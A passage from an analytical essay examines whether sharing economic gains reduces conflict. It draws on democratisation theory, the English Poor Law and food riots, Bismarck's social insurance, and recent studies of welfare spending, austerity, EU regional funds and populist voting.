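The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2014) argue in *Inequality and Democratization* that the people who pressed for a say in government were newly prosperous groups, such as merchants, manufacturers and professionals. These groups had wealth but no power, and they wanted protection from a state that could seize or tax their property. For this reason, they think the fear of redistribution is the wrong place to start. The vote would then be a promise that the state will not take property, and it would be little evidence that the state will share. This explains the 1832 Reform Act better than Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because the Act gave the vote to property owners and left the labourers out.

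The theory that reform was meant to protect property explains 1867 less well. Parliament gave the vote that year to many people who owned very little, which few prosperous Britons wanted. Lord Elcho, who led opponents of reform, complained that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that the Conservatives passed the Act to win votes, because it added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong, and the party lost the next election. The two theories may therefore apply to different stages, with protection for property coming first and power for workers a generation later.

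The model assumes that the elite could have paid transfers if they had wanted to. A different objection comes from Besley and Persson, who treat the power to tax as something a state has to build. Zissimos explains in *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* that a ruling elite has reason not to build a strong tax system, because others could later use it to take the elite's wealth. He cites evidence from Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen that European countries typically had no domestic redistributive taxes before they extended the vote.

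Suppose the elite's government in the worked example could collect only 10 per cent. Even if a threat came every year, the poor would get at most 0.46, less than the 0.50 from revolt, so transfers would be too small at any value of q. Giving the poor the vote would help only if the new government quickly learned to collect more. Zissimos points out that governments could already tax trade, and argues that the British and Prussian elites used trade policy as a temporary concession to put off democracy. Even without an income tax, then, an elite may have had something to offer, but the form of the offer depended on what the state could already collect.

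The historian Walter Scheidel (2017) is more pessimistic. In *The Great Leveler* he argues that only mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. Some of Acemoglu and Robinson's cases fit this view. Germany and Sweden became full democracies amid the turmoil at the end of the First World War, and large-scale redistribution followed in both. Britain is a counterexample if the usual figures are right. Its Gini coefficient for income fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901 without any such disaster, although nineteenth-century data are poor and part of the fall came from a growing number of skilled workers. Even if Scheidel is right about large reductions in inequality, a modest insurance scheme might calm a conflict or leave a useful institution behind while barely changing who is rich.

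Rulers also do not always make the deliberate choice that the model describes. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that threats led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. But Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice might explain at most about a third of them. He thinks that in more than two thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that let it in. Those countries could still have had a commitment problem, but the elite would not have extended the vote to solve it.

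### Taking the vote back

The 2000 model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the elite have granted it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed. But France, one of their cases, gave all men the vote after the revolution of February 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

Acemoglu and Robinson's next model, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), drops the assumption and allows the elite to overthrow a democracy. A coup is most tempting in a recession, when the turmoil destroys less income. The poor now have a commitment problem too. They would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but the rich have no reason to believe that taxes will stay low once the danger has passed.

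In a more unequal country, the poor majority wants a higher tax and the rich gain more from a coup. Very unequal countries may therefore alternate between democracy and dictatorship, as Argentina did. It gave all men an effective vote in 1912, but coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976 each ended democracy before it returned for good in 1983. Giving people the vote is therefore a more reliable promise to share in fairly equal countries, although the poor there have less need of such a promise.

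### One-off payments and entitlements

In this model's worked example, the largest possible single payment covers less than a fifth of what the poor would gain from revolt. An emergency payment can therefore prevent a revolt only if people have little to gain from revolting or expect more payments.

An entitlement, unlike a one-off payment, continues after the threat has passed. Suppose again that a threat comes in one year out of five. Payments that stop in quiet years are worth only 0.45 a year to the poor, so they revolt. If a law keeps payments at 40 per cent of the full rate in quiet years, the offer is worth just over 0.50 and they accept. So an entitlement can be fairly small and still prevent a revolt, provided the elite cannot easily end it. Acemoglu and Robinson remark that governments seem to find social security harder to cut than other redistributive programmes, and ask whether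 its founders intended it as a commitment.

An elite with all the power could repeal a law that shares the gains as soon as protests ended. For people to believe the promise, something else has to make repeal difficult, such as independent courts or a large group of recipients who will defend their benefit.

The elite can also transfer assets. If the poor in the example owned just over 0.5 of capital each instead of 0.4, they would earn more in peace than by revolting, and the elite would not need to pay them again. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may have happened in South Korea and Taiwan, which carried out land reforms around 1950 because they feared communist revolution. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland. Both countries were fairly equal afterwards, and neither became a democracy until much later. This is some of the better historical support for sharing early, but it also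 suggests that early sharing can delay people's right to take part in government. Announcing an asset transfer is also risky because, in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the rich may stage a coup before the reform takes effect, as happened in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973.

The timing of an offer affects how people read it. In *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson suppose that the poor cannot tell whether a government is strong enough to defeat a revolt. If weak governments make small concessions as often as stronger ones do, people may take a concession as a sign of weakness and demand more. They cite Tocqueville, who thought Louis XVI helped cause the French Revolution by calling the Estates-General, a national assembly, in 1789. Their model covers only times of unrest, but it suggests an advantage of sharing early, since an offer made in calm times is less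 likely to look like a sign of weakness.

In these models, rulers who face no threat have no reason to offer anything. Early sharing therefore needs another motive, which might be a sense of justice or uncertainty about who will end up rich. Such uncertainty can make a guaranteed share attractive even to people who now hold power.

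## Relief and insurance during industrialisation in England and Germany

England made poor relief compulsory more than 150 years before its first cotton mills, so the Poor Law comes closer to a test of early sharing than most policies do. Germany passed its health insurance law in 1883, when industrialisation was well under way and socialists already sat in parliament. Researchers have compared places that got more from each policy with places that got less, to see whether helping workers and the poor reduced conflict.

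### How the Poor Law worked

In the sixteenth century English grain prices rose much faster than wages, and Henry VIII closed the monasteries, which had provided much of the country's charity. Parliament then passed a series of laws, ending with the Act of 1601, that made every parish look after its own poor. The economic historian George Boyer sees these laws as an attempt to prevent starvation and keep public order. Parish overseers charged a property tax, the poor rate, and used it to support the old and the sick, find apprenticeships for poor children and set the able-bodied to work. By the late seventeenth century about two-thirds of the money went to weekly pensions and the rest to short-term help, often for men who were ill or out of work.

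The economists Greif and Iyigun explain in *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (2013) that the English poor had a well-defined legal right to relief, funded by a special tax. On the continent, local officials usually decided whom to help and relied on a mixture of donations, subsidies and general taxes. An Act of 1662 limited the English right by tying each person to one parish and allowing other parishes to send away newcomers who looked likely to need support. Boyer thinks parishes used this power mainly against single women, older workers and men with large families.

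The poor rate was charged mostly on land and buildings. A mill owner therefore paid according to the rent the mill might fetch, regardless of how much profit its machines made. Relief could compensate people who lost work to a new technology, but it gave nobody a share of the profits from it.

English poor relief cost just under 1 per cent of national income in 1696, about 1 per cent around 1750 and 2.7 per cent at its peak in 1818–20, according to Boyer. Greif and Iyigun put the peak at about 2.5 per cent. By then relief supported about 11 per cent of the population and may have raised the average income of the poorest 40 per cent by 14 to 25 per cent.

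English poor relief was more unusual in some periods than in others. In *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, Greif and Iyigun (2012) report that England spent 7.5 times as much per head as France in the 1780s, and in the 1820s 2.5 times as much as the Netherlands and five times as much as Belgium. Boyer, using Peter Lindert's figures, says the gap with the continent was fairly small before 1795 and again after 1834. The disagreement about the 1780s matters because Greif and Iyigun think relief helps explain why the English gave up old ways of working and farming with so little violence. If English relief was only a little more generous than its neighbours' until 1795, it is a weak explanation for a calm that began much earlier.

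### Relief and food riots

Some people at the time made an argument close to the early-sharing claim. Sir Frederick Eden, who published a survey of the English poor in 1797, wrote that machines made the nation richer while putting industrious people out of work. He wanted relief to reduce the harm without holding back the machines. He thought the alternative was to follow the Turks, who had kept out the printing press to protect their copyists' livelihoods.

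Greif and Iyigun tested the idea on 39 English counties. They measured relief per person in 1685, 1750, 1776, 1784, 1803 and 1815, and counted the food riots in the years after each date. In these riots, crowds typically seized grain from dealers or bakers when bread was expensive. After adjusting for each county's region, population, wealth, earlier riots and dependence on markets, they estimated how riots differed between counties one standard deviation apart in relief.

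| Years covered | Comparison | Food riots where relief was one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1685–1830 | All periods together | 53 per cent fewer |
| 1685–1830 | Counties within the same period | Fewer, but not statistically significant |
| 1685–1814 | Counties within the same period | Nearly 60 per cent fewer |
| 1816–1830 | Counties within the same period | More |

The headline figure of 53 per cent mixes differences between counties with differences between periods, and both relief and riots changed a great deal over the 145 years for many reasons. When Greif and Iyigun compared counties only within the same period, the link between relief and riots over the whole span was too uncertain to count as evidence. It reappeared when they dropped the years after 1815, but only at the 90 per cent confidence level, which is weak. When they compared each county with its own past, two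 of their three methods gave a strong negative link and the third gave almost none.

Their measure of relief is also indirect. For most dates they used the total tax that a county raised for local spending, and only part of this went to the poor, so the figure is an upper bound. Some of the rest may also have helped prevent riots. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (2013), a revised version of the paper, found that counties with more relief also spent much more on law enforcement. Allowing for this spending left the result much the same, but they had no figures for many counties and entered zero for those, so better policing could still explain some of the calm.

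Parishes also tended to pay more relief after bad harvests and riots, which probably hides some of its effect in reducing riots. The revised version therefore predicted each county's relief from its losses in the Black Death and its amount of usable land. Relief again appeared to reduce riots, though the effect shrank over time to little or nothing after 1800. But both factors predict relief poorly, and either could have affected riots in other ways, so this check adds little evidence.

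Taken together, the estimates make it fairly likely that relief reduced food riots in the eighteenth century. It seems to have done so by preventing a county's first riot, since relief had no clear effect on the number of riots once there had been at least one.

This is only indirect evidence for the premise, because people who rioted over the price of bread were not necessarily protesting against new technology. Greif and Iyigun counted 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, of which 21 were about food and 13 were against new technology. The study of counties does not test whether relief prevented machine breaking. It does cover protests over land and enclosure, which were a response to economic change, and counties with more relief had more of these protests. A few shillings in a hungry winter did not make up for a labourer's permanent loss of the use of a common.

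### Why the link reversed

Greif and Iyigun explain the reversal after 1815 with the economist Thomas Malthus's theory that relief encouraged the poor to marry early and have more children, which lowered wages and increased poverty. They found that more relief went with slower population growth until some time between the 1770s and the early 1800s, and with faster growth after that. On their account, relief kept the peace for more than a century, then began to crowd the labour market with workers it had to support.

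A simpler explanation is that relief after 1815 was highest where distress was greatest. Farm prices collapsed at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, farmers cut jobs, and threshing machines removed much of the winter work that remained. Parishes in the grain-growing south and east, where labourers had most reason to riot, responded with more relief. The estimate for 1816 to 1830 uses only one observation for each of the 39 counties, so it cannot separate the effect of relief from the effect of the distress that led parishes to pay it.

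The Captain Swing riots of 1830, at the end of this period, were England's largest outbreak of violence against a labour-saving machine. The legal right to relief was more than two centuries old, but it did not stop labourers from destroying threshing machines. Relief might have been too small by then, or labourers might have wanted work and decent wages instead.

### Relief and invention

Relief might also have helped new technology to spread, if the threat of riots discourages inventors. Greif and Iyigun give the example of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. In 1733 the weavers of Colchester petitioned the king to stop the invention, and Kay moved to France. However, Colchester's weavers already had a right to relief, so the case is better evidence that unrest threatened inventors than that relief protected them.

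Greif and Iyigun looked for the same pattern in patents, using the county where each inventor lived. They write in their abstract that food riots reduced innovation. Counties with more riots did have fewer patents later, but the link was not statistically significant in any of the six versions of the estimates. More relief was associated with more patents in all six, and that link was significant in three. The patents also date from 1797 to 1820, when the calming effect of relief was fading or gone, so peace is unlikely to explain the link between relief and patents.

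Poor relief may have directly encouraged invention, because a poor inventor who could fall back on the parish had less to lose by trying something new. In 1863 Bennet Woodcroft, an official at the Patent Office, wrote that the inventions behind British manufacturing had come mostly from poor and obscure people. But the study cannot rule out that parishes that could afford high relief were also better places to start a business.

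### The dispute over Speenhamland

Sharing the gains could also do harm, by making people idle or by letting employers pay less. Critics made both accusations against the new scale of relief that magistrates agreed on at Speenhamland, in Berkshire, in May 1795. The scale guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, which rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Men with jobs could claim relief if their wages fell short of the minimum.

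Malthus and a Royal Commission of 1834 blamed parish payments that topped up low wages for laziness, large families and falling wages. Marx, Engels and other critics of capitalism accepted that relief had made the rural poor poorer, but blamed employers, who could cut wages knowing that the parish would make up the difference. In *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi added that labourers could not resist because the law forbade trade unions.

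*In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) draws on forty years of historical research to argue that both sides of the debate over Speenhamland had the facts wrong. Few parishes used the bread scale, and those that did used it mainly in years of famine prices. A historian who sampled sixteen parishes in Berkshire found that none had used it up to 1834. In Essex, Kent and Sussex, relief spending rose and fell with the price of wheat whether or not a parish had adopted a scale, so the payments were not habit-forming. Farm work did not collapse either. English wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture grew by about 8 per cent.

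Block and Somers conclude that poor relief rose because rural families were losing other income. Spinning and other cottage work had moved to northern factories, enclosure had taken away land for animals and vegetables, and winter jobs were disappearing. They also note that magistrates adopted the Speenhamland scale amid food riots, with a revolution under way in France. The best-known relief measure of the period was therefore a response to unrest, closer to a concession by frightened rulers than to sharing gains in advance.

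Boyer's work supports part of the complaint about employers, since some of the growth in relief was a subsidy to big farmers. The largest farmers dominated most rural parishes because the right to vote on parish business depended on how much property a person occupied. They laid off workers in winter, left them to live on poor relief, and rehired them for the harvest. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers paid part of the poor rate, though they hired few labourers.

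Parish relief could have affected the spread of threshing machines. A farmer who bought one and dismissed four men for the winter would save four wages, while the whole parish shared the cost of keeping the men alive. This makes a labour-saving machine more profitable for its owner, while the workers get a fraction of what they lost. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it is a reason to ask who pays for a relief scheme as well as who receives the money, because taxing the owner's neighbours does not share the machine's gains.

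### Bismarck's insurance

The German case is later and better documented. In 1877 the Socialist Workers' Party won 9.1 per cent of the vote on a programme that combined practical reforms, such as a ten-hour day, with the abolition of private property. After two attempts on the emperor's life in 1878, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck blamed the socialists without clear evidence and obtained a law against them. Within a year the government banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications. Socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals.

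Social insurance was the other half of Bismarck's policy. He said he wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". His biographer Jonathan Steinberg, in Smithsonian Magazine's *Bismarck Tried to End Socialism's Grip* (2017), calls the plan a kind of bribery that had nothing to do with social welfare.

Germany's health insurance law of June 1883 took effect in December 1884 and covered blue-collar workers outside agriculture. It paid for doctors and medicine, and gave sick workers at least half the local wage for up to thirteen weeks. Employers paid a third of the contributions and workers two-thirds, so it is unclear how much money the scheme moved from rich to poor. It did protect workers from the cost of illness, and it lengthened their lives, mainly through better medical care. Germany added accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889.

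### Who won the votes

If Bismarck's plan worked, the socialists should have done worse where the insurance reached more people. The economic historian Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, tested this in 229 Prussian constituencies over the seven elections from 1874 to 1890. The law covered only blue-collar workers, who were also the most likely to vote socialist, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the insurance with the growth of the working class.

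Kersting measured exposure to the 1883 insurance law by the number of newly insured workers as a share of the population, which averaged about 5 per cent. About 35 per cent of blue-collar workers already had cover before the law, through their factory, trade or miners' guild. This included practically all miners and about 61 per cent of textile workers, but only 18 per cent of workers in building and timber. The law therefore changed far more in a town of builders than in a mining town with the same share of blue-collar workers.

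Before the law, the socialist vote followed much the same trend whether a constituency had many or few workers who would be newly insured. Afterwards, the socialists gained more where more people were newly insured. Each extra percentage point of newly insured workers went with about 0.75 points more for the socialists in 1884. An increase of one standard deviation in newly insured workers (2.15 points) therefore went with 1.6 points more for the socialists, or about 80 per cent of their average gain of 2.05 points since 1881.

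The 80 per cent figure compares two constituencies a standard deviation apart. It does not mean that the law caused four-fifths of the socialists' gains across the country. Kersting's method would miss any votes that the law won or lost equally everywhere. He also has no records of how individuals voted, so he cannot be sure that the newly insured were the ones who turned to the socialists. He checked whether places with more newly insured workers had attracted more migrants or created more industrial jobs, and found no sign that they had.

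The two parties that supported Bismarck tended to lose votes in the same places, although that estimate is less certain. Repression did not work as planned either. Kersting found no fall in the socialist vote where the government had banned local organisations. Henry Thomson did find that expelling socialist leaders from cities reduced the party's vote, so some forms of repression may have hurt it. In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party, and Bismarck lost office.

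### Why the socialists got the credit

The socialists gained in the election of 1884, before the insurance had paid for any medical care. Voters were responding to the law's passage and to the argument over who deserved credit for it. Political scientists disagree about how voters respond when a government adopts a rival's policy. Some expect the government to win voters' trust on the issue, because it can pass laws and reach more voters. Others expect voters to keep trusting the party that raised the issue first.

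Germany fits the second view, partly because of what Bismarck said. In 1884 he told parliament that even the modest progress so far in social reform would not have happened without social democracy and the fear of it. The socialists, who had voted against the health insurance law because they wanted a broader one, repeated his words in their campaigns. Berlin's police chief thought the party was growing partly because workers believed it had won the reform for them.

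The commitment problem may have given workers a further reason to vote socialist. If rulers share only when they are afraid, workers who valued the insurance had good cause to keep them afraid. Voting for Bismarck's allies in gratitude would have removed the pressure that produced the law. Kersting does not test this idea, but it would explain why a popular benefit did not make the government that introduced it more popular.

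### Losing votes and calming opponents

Some historians say Bismarck's reforms failed because the socialist party kept growing. Others say the reforms helped to draw workers into the German state, so that by 1914 the socialists in parliament supported the war. Kersting points out that these accounts use different measures of success, since a party can become more popular and less radical at the same time.

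His evidence that the socialists became less radical is only suggestive. After the reform, 19 of the party's 24 members of parliament were willing to support a government subsidy for steamship lines, which was expected to provide work for unemployed shipyard workers but also served a colonial policy that the party opposed. Wilhelm Liebknecht, a leader who had once attacked parliamentary politics, began to favour reform. The party also put great effort into running its own health funds under the new law.

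Kersting then looked at the party's illegal newspaper, *Der Sozialdemokrat*, which represented its radical wing. If anger at the system explained the party's success, the link between insurance and votes should have been stronger where the newspaper had subscribers. It was no stronger there, and possibly weaker. But the surviving subscriber lists date from 1887 to 1890, after the reform, so they show where radicals lived but not whether their number had fallen.

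Other causes could have made the party more moderate. The ban had closed its clubs and newspapers, which left parliament as its main public platform and gave more influence to its members there, who were the most inclined to compromise. The party's growth may also have moderated it, since a party with a chance of changing laws has more to lose from a revolution. Its moderation did not prevent the revolution that overthrew the empire in 1918, though that came only after four years of war.

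Bismarck wanted the insurance to win loyalty, and by that standard it failed. The premise that sharing reduces conflict, however, requires only that opponents pursue their demands through elections and laws instead of violence, which they can do even as the government loses support. Election results are therefore a poor test of whether sharing has kept the peace, since a rising vote for the opposition may mean that angry people have found a lawful way to press their case.

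It also gives governments a weak incentive to share. Those who introduced the insurance lost votes, while the whole country, including later governments, benefited from a calmer opposition.

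## Compensation during deindustrialisation and automation since 1990

By 1990 the countries of Western Europe had been paying unemployment benefits and pensions for decades. They then lost many of their remaining factory jobs to foreign competition and automation. Researchers can therefore test whether sharing already in place reduces conflict over later economic change. They have mostly measured conflict by the vote for populist parties, which set ordinary people against an elite. These votes measure discontent rather than harm to government.

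### The compensation hypothesis

The compensation hypothesis holds that people will accept an economic change that harms some of them if the state makes up for the losses. It began as an idea about trade. The political scientist David Cameron in 1978 and the economist Dani Rodrik in 1998 noted that countries more open to trade tend to have larger governments, and suggested that their citizens need more protection from the world economy. Peter Katzenstein argued in 1985 that the small states of Western Europe could not do without trade and so built broad safety nets.

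Foster and Frieden, in *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, extend the hypothesis to the loss of industrial jobs, whether caused by trade or technology. They studied 189 elections in 17 Western European countries between 1990 and 2017, controlling for unemployment, income per head, corruption and the speed at which each country lost industrial jobs. The link between government spending and the populist vote depended on the type of spending.

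| Type of spending | Average share of national income | Populist vote where spending was higher |
|---|---|---|
| All cash benefits, including pensions | 14.2 per cent | No clear difference |
| Payments to people out of work | 1.3 per cent | Lower |
| Training, job search and subsidies to employers | 0.8 per cent | No clear difference |

In countries where total labour-market spending was one standard deviation higher, the predicted populist vote was 7.2 per cent instead of 10.5. Losing industrial jobs was also associated with a smaller rise in the populist vote in those countries. Foster and Frieden write that all the kinds of spending they measured had this cushioning effect, but in their estimates total cash benefits had the opposite effect, apparently because much of that money goes to pensions, which do little for workers who lose their jobs in middle age.

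They then analysed individual voters, using about 140,000 responses to the European Social Survey from 16 countries. Labour-market spending 25 per cent above the mean was associated with a fall in the average voter's chance of backing a populist party from 13 to 7 per cent. A 20 per cent cut from the 1995 level was associated with a rise of six percentage points according to their introduction, but more than seven according to their results. The link with cuts was stronger among people who had been unemployed for three months or more and among those who found it very difficult to live on their income.

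Foster and Frieden warn against strong causal conclusions, because governments set these policies nationally and for reasons that may also affect votes. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, since a quarter more labour-market spending costs at most about 0.6 per cent of national income and seems unlikely to halve the populist vote by itself. Although the survey is large, everyone in a country lives under the same benefit system, so the comparison is effectively between 16 countries. When Foster and Frieden separated left-wing from right-wing populists, the link between cuts and populist voting fell just short of statistical significance for the left and disappeared for the right, whose parties have gained most from automation.

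### The opposite result

Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, found little sign that compensation changed how workers exposed to technological change voted. She combined 20 waves of an international survey and compared countries by their early-retirement benefits, public services and labour-market rules. Exposed workers were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Where spending and regulation did matter, they were associated with more voting for both left-wing and right-wing populists among these workers.

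Foster and Frieden mainly ask whether a country with generous unemployment benefits has fewer populist voters, while Gingrich asks whether generosity changes the votes of workers whom technology threatens. This could explain some of the difference between their results, since a safety net could reassure the wider population without winning over the people with most to lose. But Foster and Frieden found that the link between cuts and populist voting was strongest among people in difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with Gingrich's result. The kinds of spending may explain more of the difference, because early retirement takes a worker out of the labour market for good, while unemployment benefit covers a gap between jobs.

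*Cushion or Catalyst?* (2018), a think-tank paper, suggests that welfare spending can reduce and increase support for the populist radical right at the same time. It finds that economically vulnerable people were less likely to vote for the populist radical right in countries that redistributed more. But generous welfare also made immigration matter more to voters' decisions, so people with fairly moderate views on migration became more likely to vote for these parties. A simple average across all voters would mix the two effects together.

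### Cuts in Britain

Comparing places within one country removes many of the differences between national systems. In 2010, Britain's coalition government began cutting public spending to reduce the deficit, a programme known as austerity. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer used the uneven effects of these cuts to study support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union.

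Spending per person by local districts fell by 23.4 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2015, with falls ranging from 6.2 to 46.3 per cent across districts. A separate estimate put the yearly loss from welfare reform at £914 for each working-age adult in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London. Fetzer compared how the vote changed after the cuts in districts that lost more and districts that lost less. He estimates that austerity raised UKIP's vote share by between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points. Since places with a high UKIP vote also tended to vote Leave in the 2016 referendum, he calculates that support for Leave, which won with 51.9 per cent, could have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts.

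The cuts were deepest in the poorest districts, which had the most people on benefits, and those districts might have turned to UKIP anyway. But surveys that followed the same people over time show that people moved towards UKIP after losing benefits themselves, and became more likely to think that public officials did not care about them. One such loss came from the "bedroom tax", which reduced housing benefit for tenants of social housing with a spare room. This is good evidence that cuts produced discontent. The claim about the referendum is weaker, because it assumes that each vote austerity gained for UKIP also became a vote for Leave.

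Baccini and Sattler (2020) found a similar pattern in Western countries since the early 1990s. Austerity increased the populist vote in regions with many low-skilled workers and a large manufacturing sector, and had little effect elsewhere. Spending cuts seem to do the most political damage where economic change has already left people vulnerable.

### Cuts in Sweden

Sweden had one of the most generous welfare states in the world, yet its radical-right party, the Sweden Democrats, grew from 2.9 per cent of the national vote in 2006 to 12.9 per cent in 2014. *Economic Losers and Political Winners* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2019) links this rise to two events. A centre-right government elected in 2006 cut taxes on earnings and reduced social insurance to "make work pay". The financial crisis of 2008 then made jobs less secure, particularly in occupations that machines could take over.

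More than 35 per cent of Swedish adults had no stable work. Their average disposable income stopped growing in 2006, while the incomes of people in stable jobs kept rising. According to an article in ProMarket, the income gap between the two groups grew by 20 per cent during the periods of centre-right rule. The Sweden Democrats gained more in municipalities where this gap had widened more, and in those with more workers at risk from automation. Allowing for local immigration did not change the result.

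People without stable work and workers at risk from automation did not turn to the left, which had traditionally defended redistribution. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest this was because they no longer trusted the established parties and saw few people like themselves among those parties' politicians. The two groups made up about half of the population, but more than 60 per cent of the Sweden Democrats' local politicians and only 30 per cent of other parties'. Attitudes to immigration mattered too, since the people without stable work who left the governing parties after the reforms were those with strong anti-immigration views.

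This evidence is weaker than Fetzer's. Dal Bó and colleagues call the link between the party's rise and the two events descriptive, and the abstract of the published version, *Economic and Social Outsiders but Political Insiders*, focuses on marginalised groups and does not mention the reforms. Still, the Swedish case makes it hard to argue that high welfare spending is enough to prevent a backlash.

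### Extra money in Italy

Extra spending may not reduce discontent, even if cuts increase it. The best tests come from the European Union's regional funds, which give far more money to regions whose income per head is below 75 per cent of the EU average. Towns that are alike in most ways may therefore receive very different amounts if they are on opposite sides of a regional border.

Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2022), in *Populist Voting and Losers' Discontent*, compared Italian towns within 50 kilometres of the border between Lazio and Molise, which did not qualify for extra funds in 2007–2013, and Campania and Puglia, which did. Towns on the southern side received about €125 more per person each year, roughly 1 per cent of disposable income. The two sides had similar exposure to robots, Chinese imports, immigration and austerity. To measure populism, Albanese and colleagues averaged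 experts' scores for how strongly each party attacked the elite, from 0 to 100, weighted by each town's votes in the 2013 general election. The average was 5 points lower on the side with more money, or about 9 per cent. Comparing towns across an imaginary border 50 kilometres further north or south showed no such difference, as one would expect if the funds were the cause.

The size of the effect depends on the definition of populism. In the 2019 version, Albanese and colleagues averaged hostility to elites with authoritarian views and found a fall of only 5 per cent, because the funds had no effect on authoritarian voting.

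The money also reduced turnout, which was 9 percentage points lower in the towns with more funding, according to a 2019 VoxEU column. The funds reduced populist votes without adding to other parties' votes, so they probably calmed some people who would have cast a protest vote, and those people stayed at home instead of supporting another party.

### Extra money across Europe

Gold and Lehr (2025), in *Paying Off Populism*, extended the test to European Parliament elections across the EU between 1999 and 2019. They compared regions just below the 75 per cent line with regions just above it. They also studied western regions that lost their funding because the admission of poorer countries in 2004 lowered the EU average, which put those regions above the line. In a third comparison, they matched similar districts that fell on different sides of the line because of how rich or poor their neighbours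 were. The funds reduced the far-right vote by about 2.5 percentage points and left the far-left vote unchanged. Trust in democratic institutions rose in the funded regions.

British results differ. Gold and Lehr report a study by Crescenzi and colleagues that compared Wales with south-west England. It found that EU funds had no effect on the Brexit vote on average, but reduced hostility to the EU where they improved the local labour market. Albanese and colleagues mention another British study, in which Becker and colleagues suggested that voters might see EU money as a handout and a sign of dependence on foreigners. The Brexit referendum is also an unusual test, because people were voting on whether to leave the organisation that paid the money.

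Lang and Lattmann (2026), in *A False Promise for the Left Behind*, matched regional funding with surveys of more than a million people between 1990 and 2019 to see who responds to the funds. Funding raised support for the EU by about 7 percentage points overall and by 14 to 16 points among managers. The effects were smaller and not statistically significant among unskilled manufacturing workers and people outside the labour force. The difference in effect between managers and people outside the labour force was statistically significant, but the difference between managers and unskilled workers was not.

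Lang and Lattmann attribute this to the way the money reaches people. Firms have to apply for it, large and productive firms are better at applying, and managers run the projects. Their finding does not contradict Gold and Lehr's, because it concerns support for the EU rather than voting against the far right. But it raises the possibility that the funds took votes from the far right mainly among people who had lost little.

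### Cuts and expectations

One reason the studies disagree is that people judge their income against what they expected, as well as by its size. In Panunzi, Pavoni and Tabellini's model of elections, economically disappointed voters become willing to take risks and so prefer the riskier candidate, even if that candidate offers them less redistribution.

Suppose a worker expects £25,000 a year. A safe party would deliver £21,000, and a risky party offers an even chance of £25,000 or £16,000, an average of £20,500. If people feel a gain or loss in proportion to the square root of its size, the safe offer feels like a loss of √4,000, or about 63, and the gamble like a loss of ½ × √9,000, or about 47, so the worker prefers the gamble. A worker who expected only £16,000 would feel the safe offer as a gain of about 71 and the gamble as a gain of about 47, and would choose the safe party.

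On this view, a benefit creates an expectation, and cutting it causes anger even if the remaining benefit is generous by international standards. In the EU in 2001, a single person on the average wage who lost a job could expect 43 per cent of previous earnings after 18 months without work, but by 2018 the figure was 31 per cent. A government that shares gains early and later withdraws the benefit may therefore provoke some of the conflict that sharing was meant to prevent.

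The British and Swedish studies cannot show whether cuts do more harm than equal increases do good, since both cover periods of cuts. Gold and Lehr's study comes closer because it has estimates both for regions that had EU funding and for regions that lost it. The two sets of estimates were broadly in line, which suggests that extra money helps and that withdrawing it does no large additional harm. But the EU phased the money out gradually, and a region's grant is less personal than someone's housing benefit.

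### Money and status

A benefit replaces income, but it may do nothing for someone who feels that people like them have lost their place in society. In its summary of Gingrich's work, the British research institute IFOW reports that losing income to automation pushes voters to the left, while losing status pushes them to the populist right. That would explain why affected workers in her data moved in both directions.

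An American experiment gives some support to this view. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc showed 3,505 US citizens accounts of layoffs with different causes. Accounts of layoffs due to offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad, increased support for a populist response more than accounts of layoffs due to technology. The increase was largest among people who believed that offshoring mostly cost white workers their jobs. Because the cause of the layoffs mattered, people seem to have been reacting to more than lost income.

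The experiment separates money from status better than any of the election studies, because a real benefit cut reduces income and standing together. However, it measured attitudes immediately after people read a short text, and it did not offer anyone compensation. The experiment also implies that compensation for automation may face different politics from compensation for trade. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, offered income support and retraining to workers who lost jobs to imports, but not to those replaced by machines, so its record would be an uncertain guide to a scheme for automation.

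### Benefits that people notice

Voters may also fail to respond to a benefit because they do not know about it. Lang and Lattmann tested this in Germany in 2025 by telling some of about 2,000 respondents about the EU's regional funds and showing them a picture of a sign at a funded project. The information improved attitudes only among people with senior jobs, high incomes or a good education. In other surveys, people of lower rank were less likely to say that they had benefited from the funds, even after allowing for whether they had heard of the funds. Publicity alone would not solve the problem, because many of the people it reached had gained little from the funds.

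Leonardi and Fregoni (2024) found that Italian towns affected by hospital closures voted more for populists in the 2008, 2013 and 2018 elections, while local economic losses were only weakly linked to the vote. Hospitals also serve people who have never lost a job, so closing one can anger a whole town. This suggests that shared services may matter as much as payments to the unemployed, but the study covers hospital closures and cannot show that opening a hospital would reduce the populist vote.

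### Paying losers or creating winners

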